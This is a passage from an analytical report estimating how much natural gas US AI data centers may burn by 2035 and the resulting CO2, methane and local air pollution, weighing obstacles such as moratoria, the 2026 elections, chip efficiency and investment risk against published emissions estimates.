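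Between 2000 and 2023, developers completed 31% of the gas plants they proposed, according to Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?*. The rate was lower in the Southeast (28%) and the West (18%), two regions where utilities have monopolies. Thomas, Cleanview's founder, applied a rate of 30% to the 378 GW and got about 11 GW a year over a decade, according to an Axios extract on the website Human Progress. That is slightly more than the country built in an average year from 2005 to 2024.

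The same rate would give 57 GW of plants for data centers. The table shows how much gas they would burn at 60% utilization and a heat rate of 9,000 Btu/kWh.

| Share of the 189 GW that opens | Plants | Gas use |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (only those under construction) | 17 GW | 2.1 Bcf/d |
| 15% | 28 GW | 3.5 Bcf/d |
| 30% | 57 GW | 7.1 Bcf/d |
| 50% | 95 GW | 11.8 Bcf/d |

Press accounts of the September projection put on-site gas at 2.9 to 3.4 Bcf/d. Developers could reach that by completing 12% to 14% of the list, less than half the historical completion rate. So a high failure rate is no reason to lower the projection for on-site plants further. That projection would be too low if developers completed plants at the historical rate and ran them most of the time.

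A data center may also open without its planned on-site power plant by using grid power instead. Suppose 10 GW of on-site gas plants that would have run at 62% of capacity are never built. Gas use falls by 1.3 Bcf/d if the data centers don't open either, but by only about 0.5 Bcf/d if they use grid power, because gas plants also supply much of the grid.

The 30% rate may be a poor guide to the next ten years, and it could be too high or too low. It measures the share of plants, not gigawatts, and the projects now on the list include some of the largest ever proposed. Many have only been announced, which costs a developer very little. Martos says it is "nearly impossible nowadays" to tell fanciful proposals from real ones.

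On the other hand, developers of earlier plants usually had to wait for permission to connect to the grid and then hope for good electricity prices. An on-site plant can avoid the wait, and its customer may be one of the richest companies in the world. Some plants from the last years of the period Cleanview studied may still open, which would raise the historical rate.

Projects under construction should have a much higher completion rate than the average. Assuming builders finish 90% of the 52 GW under construction, developers need to complete only a fifth of the capacity not yet under construction to reach 30% overall. Projects that aren't on today's list could also open in time. A company that decides in 2030 to install piston engines could have them running well before 2035.

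### Moratoria and the 2026 elections

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can use at least 50 MW, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Another agency is studying the effects of these data centers in the meantime. The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, as Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes.

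Hochul had said a few weeks earlier that data centers were a matter for local governments. By then the legislature had passed a stricter moratorium, 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*.

Developers had requested nearly 12 GW of grid power for data centers in New York as of May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. If all of those data centers would otherwise have been built and the state blocked them permanently, the gas projection would fall by about 1.2 Bcf/d. The actual effect is probably a small fraction of this, because many requests never become data centers, the state's pause is meant to be temporary, and developers can build in other states.

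Legislators across the country filed more than 300 bills about data centers. By July, fifteen state legislatures had considered temporary bans, and nearly half of those attempts had failed, according to Latitude Media. In August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data center projects before they could connect to the state's main grid. Doug Giuffre of CERA told S&P Global that such steps might lead CERA to lower its demand forecast.

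In the midterm elections on November 3, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive option in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned all data centers, and others banned those using more than 25 MW. In Wisconsin, a measure that passed requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, which is far less than a large data center costs.

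The state elections could matter more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses in construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had urged Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. Political groups funded by AI investors spent millions of dollars during the campaign and achieved little.

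Opponents object to data centers' water and electricity use, the noise of their cooling systems and their effect on utility bills. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported the stricter New York bill, also cites air pollution and a threat to jobs, and says working people get little in return. In Texas, opponents were also angry about tax breaks. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost about $3.3 billion, and an organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters compared such subsidies with the closing of their schools.

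Supporters argue that data centers bring jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, called data centers a tremendous economic opportunity for the state, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). He later lost the seat to Sherrod Brown, whose campaign called him "the face of data centers", although voters had many other reasons for their choice.

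Local bans mostly move data centers, since a developer turned away by one town can try another, so national gas use may hardly change. Restrictions in several large states at once would be harder to avoid, and Texas matters most. If Texas kept its present share of US capacity, about 19%, it would add 28 GW by 2035. Blocking all of that permanently, with no replacement elsewhere, would cut projected gas use by 2.8 Bcf/d. A two-year pause followed by construction at the old pace would cut it by about 0.6 Bcf/d.

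Delaying every new US data center by a year would cut the 2035 total by about 15 GW and the gas projection by 1.5 Bcf/d. The reduction in Kennedy's backlash case is larger, at 4.5 Bcf/d, partly because it also includes turbine shortages.

BloombergNEF made its projection before the elections, so it couldn't account for the results. But candidates' promises aren't laws, and governors who want the tax revenue may settle for stricter rules. In Ohio, 71% of people polled in October favored a temporary ban on new data centers, which makes the issue harder for politicians there to ignore.

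### Efficient chips and the demand for computing

Data centers would also burn less gas if they needed less electricity. If average use in 2035 were 10% lower than BloombergNEF expects, gas use would grow by about 2 Bcf/d less.

Better chips and models might achieve this, because both reduce the energy a given task takes. The effect on total electricity depends on how many more tasks people then run:

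electricity use = number of tasks × energy per task

If the energy per task halves, electricity use falls only if the number of tasks less than doubles. It falls by a quarter if the number of tasks grows by half, but rises by half if the number triples. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because they made steam power cheaper and industry used more engines.

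The argument applies to AI more strongly when models need less computing than when chips only use less electricity. At $70 per megawatt-hour, running one megawatt of chips for a year takes about $0.6 million of electricity, while the chips rent for $10–12 million. Halving their electricity use would therefore cut the price of computing by only about 3%, too little to attract many new customers. A model that needs half as much computing for the same answer saves on chips as well, so its price can fall by nearly half, and companies may then use AI for work that had been too expensive.

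The shortage of power is another reason to expect more efficient chips to save little gas. When a data center can't get more electricity, its owner can use these chips to do more computing with the same supply, so gas use stays the same.

BloombergNEF's estimate from chip sales implies that the chips would need about 227 GW of US capacity in 2033, compared with roughly 164 GW in the base case, if growth between 2030 and 2035 is steady. Efficiency gains would have to cut the power needed for those chips by 28% to bring it down to the base case. Smaller gains would mostly reduce the shortage.

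The demand for AI could still level off eventually while chips and models keep improving. Electricity use would then fall short of the forecast.

### Using less power at peak hours

Some data centers can cut their power use when the grid is short, for example by pausing model training. This reduces the number of power plants the grid needs but hardly changes total gas use.

If all US data centers in 2035 cut their average use of 120 GW by a quarter during the 100 hours of the year when the grid is most strained, utilities could do without about 30 GW of plants or batteries. The cut would save only 3 TWh of the 1,050 TWh the data centers would use that year, and about 0.05 Bcf/d of gas. The gas savings would disappear if the data centers finished the paused work later or switched to gas generators.

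Flexibility could even raise gas use, because utilities can connect a flexible data center sooner, and it then draws power for the other 8,660 hours of the year. Flexibility also makes BloombergNEF's capacity forecast easier to reach, particularly if turbines stay scarce.

### A fall in AI investment

A loss of investor confidence could have the largest effect of any obstacle. If developers opened no new data centers for three years and then resumed at about 15 GW a year, capacity in 2035 would be about 45 GW lower, and gas growth about 4.5 Bcf/d lower. The slowdown would take a while, since developers would probably finish most of the buildings already under construction.

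By autumn 2026, there was little sign of a slowdown. GE Vernova's total equipment orders rose 96% in the third quarter, to $29.3 billion, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a German stock market report. In April, bankers and developers at a BloombergNEF conference said that power projects had plenty of capital but too few bankers to arrange the deals, according to Bloomberg's *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power* (2026). But orders were also strong in 2000, shortly before the last turbine boom collapsed.

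### What BloombergNEF already allows for

| Test case | Less gas growth by 2035 | Already in the projection? |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova stays at 20 GW a year | Up to 1.7 Bcf/d | Unclear |
| 10 GW of on-site plants fail | 0.5–1.3 Bcf/d | Largely, through completion rates |
| Every new data center opens a year late | 1.5 Bcf/d | Only delays like those of the past |
| Average electricity use is 10% lower | 2 Bcf/d | Unclear |
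| Three years without new data centers | 4.5 Bcf/d | Probably not |

BloombergNEF knew about the turbine shortage before it made the projection. Its analyst Katrina White warned of rising turbine costs and supply bottlenecks at the April conference, but the firm hasn't published how much it lowers its projection to account for them. It also allows for slow grid connections, and its use of past completion rates accounts for some of the risk from inexperienced developers.

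Adding up the losses in the table would overstate the total, because a project can fail only once. If local opposition stopped 15% of new data centers and a lack of money stopped 30% of the rest, together they would stop 40.5%, not 45%. One obstacle can also make another less severe. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, told investors that other turbine buyers had put off decisions because so much of the supply was going to data centers. If AI investment fell, those buyers could get turbines sooner, and utilities might build some of the same gas plants for other customers.

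## Emissions from the projected gas use

If developers overcome these obstacles and gas use grows by 15 Bcf/d, power plants will emit about 300 million metric tons more carbon dioxide (CO2) each year. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas produces about 55 kilograms of CO2:

15 million thousand cubic feet per day × 55 kg × 365 days = 301 million metric tons per year

Each additional Bcf/d therefore adds about 20 million tons, and 18 Bcf/d would add 361 million.

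US power plants emitted 1,485 million metric tons of CO2 in 2025, according to government data reported by Fortune. Burning the projected 15 Bcf/d of additional gas would produce 20% of that amount, and burning 18 Bcf/d would produce 24%. Rhodium Group estimated total US emissions in 2025 at 5.35 billion metric tons of CO2 equivalent, according to the Institute for Energy Research. (CO2 equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.) Emissions from the additional 15 Bcf/d would equal 5.6% of that total.

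Data centers emit much less today. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the largest ones emit about 45 million metric tons a year, or between 37 and 54 million depending on how heavily they run.

### Methane leaks

Some gas escapes from wells, pipelines and processing plants before anyone burns it. Methane traps far more heat than CO2 but breaks down much sooner, so its warming effect relative to CO2 depends on the period measured. According to the UN's climate science panel, a ton of methane from fossil fuels causes about as much warming as 30 tons of CO2 over 100 years, or 83 tons over 20 years.

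A thousand cubic feet of gas contains roughly 18 kg of methane. If L is the share of production that leaks and W is 30 or 83, total emissions for each thousand cubic feet burned are:

kg of CO2 equivalent = 55 + 18 × W × L ÷ (1 − L)

Dividing by 1 − L accounts for the extra gas that producers have to extract to make up for leaks. At a leak rate of 3%, three cubic feet escape for every 97 that reach a customer.

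*Data Crunch* (Fleming and Su, 2025), a report for the Center for Biological Diversity, cites a study that put the US leak rate at 2% to 3%. It also cites a rate near 10% in New Mexico's part of the Permian Basin.

| Leak rate | Emissions from 15 Bcf/d, counted over 100 years | Counted over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 301 million tons | 301 million tons |
| 2% | 361 million | 468 million |
| 3% | 392 million | 554 million |
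| 10% | 630 million | 1,210 million |

The national leak rates are the better guide because the gas would come from several regions. At those rates, leaks add 20% to 30% to the warming over a century, the period most official totals use, and 55% to 84% over two decades. Leak rates could fall if companies fix their equipment, but federal rules may not require them to. *Taking Stock 2026*, Rhodium Group's yearly emissions outlook (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will repeal its methane standards for oil and gas operations.

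Leaks also narrow gas's advantage over coal. Fleming and Su cite a finding that gas plants are as bad for the climate as coal plants over 20 years if 2% to 5% of the gas leaks. The formula gives results toward the upper end of that range. If coal power causes about 1,000 kg of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour, a gas plant with a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh matches it at a leak rate of about 5%. A simple-cycle plant with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu/kWh matches it at about 3%, which is within the national range. Over 100 years, the more efficient plant would match coal only at a leak rate of about 12%.

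### Gross and net emissions

The 301 million tons are gross emissions, meaning everything in the plants' exhaust. The net change is the difference between US emissions with the gas-powered data centers and US emissions if the data centers didn't exist or got their power another way.

An on-site gas plant with a heat rate of 9,000 Btu/kWh emits 477 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour. Its net effect on emissions depends on what would have happened without the plant.

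| Without the on-site plant | Emissions in that case | Net effect of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| The data center doesn't open, or runs on new solar power and batteries | 0 kg | +477 kg |
| The grid supplies it, with 69% from gas and the rest from clean plants | 307 kg | +170 kg |
| A coal plant supplies it | About 1,000 kg | About −520 kg |

Researchers use average emission factors for the grid's average mix of power sources and marginal factors for added generation, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

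Gross and net emissions from gas should be close for BloombergNEF's projection, because the 69% gas share appears to measure added generation. But the projection covers only gas. If coal plants supplied another tenth of the additional grid power, they would emit about 85 million tons more. Data centers could also raise the price of gas, which would lead other customers to burn less.

Supporters of gas point out that it has cut US emissions before. From about 2009, fracking made gas cheap, and utilities replaced coal plants with gas plants, which emit roughly half as much CO2. Kolus and colleagues expect this to continue where gas stays cheap. In their case with the cheapest gas, 34 GW of coal capacity remains in 2040, compared with 79 GW in the one with the most expensive gas.

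That argument applies when cheap gas replaces coal, but a gas plant that supplies a new data center isn't replacing a coal plant. If the added demand makes gas more expensive, utilities also have a reason to run their coal plants more. Something like this happened in 2025, when coal generation rose 13%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* (2026). The Institute for Energy Research attributes the increase to higher gas prices and rising electricity demand. Power sector emissions grew 3.8%, according to Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (2026).

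### Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates of data centers' emissions range from about 60 million to more than 600 million metric tons a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The highest emissions estimates add up plants that developers have proposed. In an August 2026 article that Fortune republished, Bloomberg News reporters took 126 GW of on-site plants from BloombergNEF's list and assumed they would run at 60% of capacity. The plants would then emit 318 million metric tons a year, the basis for the "20%" in the article's headline. At full output, they would raise power sector emissions by about a third.

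In November, BloombergNEF estimated that all the on-site plants announced by then would emit 345 million tons, or 23% of the power sector's 2025 total. Yet it said they would raise emissions by only 10% of that total, or about 149 million tons. The 10% is probably a net figure that subtracts the emissions of the grid electricity the plants would replace. BloombergNEF's estimate works out to 2.1 million tons per gigawatt, compared with 2.5 million for Bloomberg News, so the firm assumes either more efficient plants or fewer hours of use.

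The Environmental Integrity Project counted 74 plants with 143 GW of capacity. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) used the maximum emissions in the plants' permit documents where these existed and its own estimates for the rest. The total was 662 million tons, apparently US short tons, which is about 600 million metric tons. The largest project, in Portsmouth, Ohio, could emit more than New York City does.

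The environmental group Sierra Club builds on that list. In Roston and Raimonde (2026), in *New US Data Centers Projected to Emit More Carbon*, an October article for Bloomberg, the group projected that data centers would raise power sector emissions by 618 million metric tons by 2030, or 42%. More than 460 million of that would come from on-site plants, roughly as much as Mexico emits. Sierra Club's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* explains the method:

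- For the 12 on-site projects with the highest emissions, it uses the amounts in permit applications, nearly 180 million short tons.
- The other on-site projects on the Environmental Integrity Project's list add 331 million.
- For the grid, it assumes that 40% of the power from 351 GW of planned gas plants will go to data centers, which adds 170 million.

The estimate is much too high as a forecast for 2030. On-site plants with typical simple-cycle turbines would have to produce about 110 GW on average to emit 460 million tons, but BloombergNEF's forecast implies that all US data centers will draw only about 64 GW that year. Brendan Pierpont of the think tank Energy Innovation told Roston and Raimonde that such an increase was a risk but "not a foregone conclusion".

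Model studies give lower figures because they estimate net changes. For the Union of Concerned Scientists study *Data Center Power Play*, Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues (2026) modeled the US grid with and without growth in data center demand. Under current policies, the growth raises CO2 emissions in 2035 by 229 million tons, or 19%. With faster data center growth, the increase is 342 million tons, or 29%. Gas and coal supply more than 60% of the added power in the main case. The model leaves out the turbine shortage, which could reduce the role of gas, and on-site plants, which would increase it.

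Carter and colleagues at Rhodium estimate that if data centers grow faster than the firm had assumed, power sector emissions in 2035 would be 6% to 13% higher, at 1,085–1,308 million tons instead of 1,024–1,160 million. This increase of about 60 to 150 million tons understates the full effect of data center growth, because the comparison case already includes a great deal of it.

Fleming and Su estimate total emissions rather than growth. They use the IEA's forecasts of data centers' electricity use and fuel mix in 2035, include methane leaks, and get a range of 131 to 352 million tons of CO2 equivalent. The high figure is based on the IEA's faster growth case and the assumption that gas power is about as harmful as coal power.

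| Estimate | What it counts | Million metric tons a year | Compared with 2025 power sector CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Bcf/d of gas growth | Gas burned for data centers in 2035, gross | 301 | 20% |
| BloombergNEF | All announced on-site plants, gross | 345 | 23% |
| BloombergNEF | The same plants, probably net | About 149 | 10% |
| Fortune | 126 GW of on-site plants at 60–100% use, gross | 318–530 | 21–36% |
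| Bird and colleagues | 143 GW of on-site plants at maximum output | About 600 | 40% |
| Sierra Club | On-site plants and grid plants by 2030 | 618 | 42% |
| Clemmer and colleagues | All data center growth by 2035, net | 229–342 | 15–23% |
| Carter and colleagues | Faster data center growth only, in 2035, net | 61–148 | 4–10% |
| Fleming and Su | All data centers in 2035, with leaks | 131–352 | 9–24% |

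Clemmer and colleagues come closest to estimating the emissions implied by BloombergNEF's gas projection, and their range includes 301 million tons. The estimates for announced on-site plants cover far more capacity than BloombergNEF expects. Press accounts of the projection put on-site gas use at 2.9 to 3.4 Bcf/d, which would produce only about 58 to 68 million tons.

Power sector emissions could fall even as data centers emit more. Kolus and colleagues expect the sector's emissions to fall by 22% to 27% between 2025 and 2030, and to be 24% to 48% below the 2025 level in 2040, because new solar and wind farms and the decline of coal outweigh the growth in demand. But their outlook for Rhodium includes less data center growth than BloombergNEF's and no on-site plants. If 48 GW of on-site plants ran at 62% of capacity, they would emit about 124 million tons a year. Adding that to Rhodium's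 highest case for 2040 would still leave emissions about 16% below the 2025 level.

### Air pollution near the plants

Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and damage the lungs, and fine particles, which can trigger heart and asthma attacks. Bird and colleagues estimate that the 74 plants could emit 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles a year. These are mostly upper limits, because permit figures are based on a plant running as much as it is allowed to, with the required pollution controls. In most cases, the estimates exclude the data centers' backup generators.

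The best-known dispute is over xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The company began running gas turbines there in 2024 without air permits, and by spring 2025 it had as many as 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and in June 2025 it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP. xAI replied that the turbines were temporary and complied with all applicable laws. In July the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines, and xAI said that their pollution controls would make the plant the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country.

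Pollution controls greatly reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. The 35 turbines had a capacity of about 420 MW, so the law center's estimate comes to at least 2,900 tons of nitrogen oxides per gigawatt, compared with an average of about 310 for the plants in Bird and colleagues' report. Most controls add ammonia to the exhaust and pass it over a catalyst, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water but doesn't reduce CO2. Permit filings show that xAI's campuses in Tennessee and Mississippi could each emit more than 6.4 million tons of CO2 equivalent a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure*.

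Grid plants also harm people's health, though over a wider area. Clemmer and colleagues estimate that the additional pollution from supplying data centers would cause about 1,000 deaths and $32 billion in health costs between 2026 and 2035.

### Clean power purchases and carbon capture

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have promised to use only carbon-free electricity and to reach net zero emissions, with target dates of 2030 or 2040. They are pursuing these goals mainly by buying clean power. Google signed 170 agreements for more than 22 GW between 2010 and 2024, according to Clemmer and colleagues.

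Even so, Google's total emissions have risen 51% since 2019 and Microsoft's more than 23% since 2020. Amazon's rose 6% in 2024 after two years of decline. These totals include suppliers and construction, so they don't prove that the power purchases failed, but the companies' growth has outpaced their efforts to cut emissions. Amazon and Microsoft are backing two gas plants in West Texas that could together emit up to 45 million tons a year. Both companies told Bloomberg News that their climate goals haven't changed, and Amazon is looking into solar power and batteries for its site.

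These purchases offset gas emissions only if they lead to new clean plants. Carter and colleagues say the added emissions they project could be lower if the largest companies keep buying. They report that corporate buyers in all industries contracted for about 130 GW of clean power from 2014 through 2025, enough for at least 4% of US generation. But some of the clean plants in their projections probably exist because of such contracts, so subtracting the purchases from the projected emissions would count those plants twice.

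Offsetting all 301 million tons would take about 325 GW of new solar farms, assuming they run at 25% of capacity and replace power from gas plants with a heat rate of 8,000 Btu/kWh. That is two and a half times what corporate buyers contracted for in those 12 years. The four largest companies would own less than a third of the data center capacity BloombergNEF expects in 2035, although they rent space in many data centers they don't own. Smaller developers may have made no such promises.

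Carbon capture removes CO2 from a plant's exhaust so that the owner can store it underground. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy most of the power from a planned 400 MW gas plant with carbon capture in Decatur, Illinois. Few other data center developers have made similar commitments. In Clemmer and colleagues' model, gas plants with carbon capture become important only late in the period to 2050, and only under strong climate policies.

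Carbon capture also slightly increases methane leaks, because plants need more gas to power the equipment. If every plant in the projection captured 90% of its CO2 and burned 12% more gas to do so, total emissions at a 3% leak rate would fall by about 65% when methane's warming effect is measured over 100 years, but by only about 43% when it is measured over 20 years.
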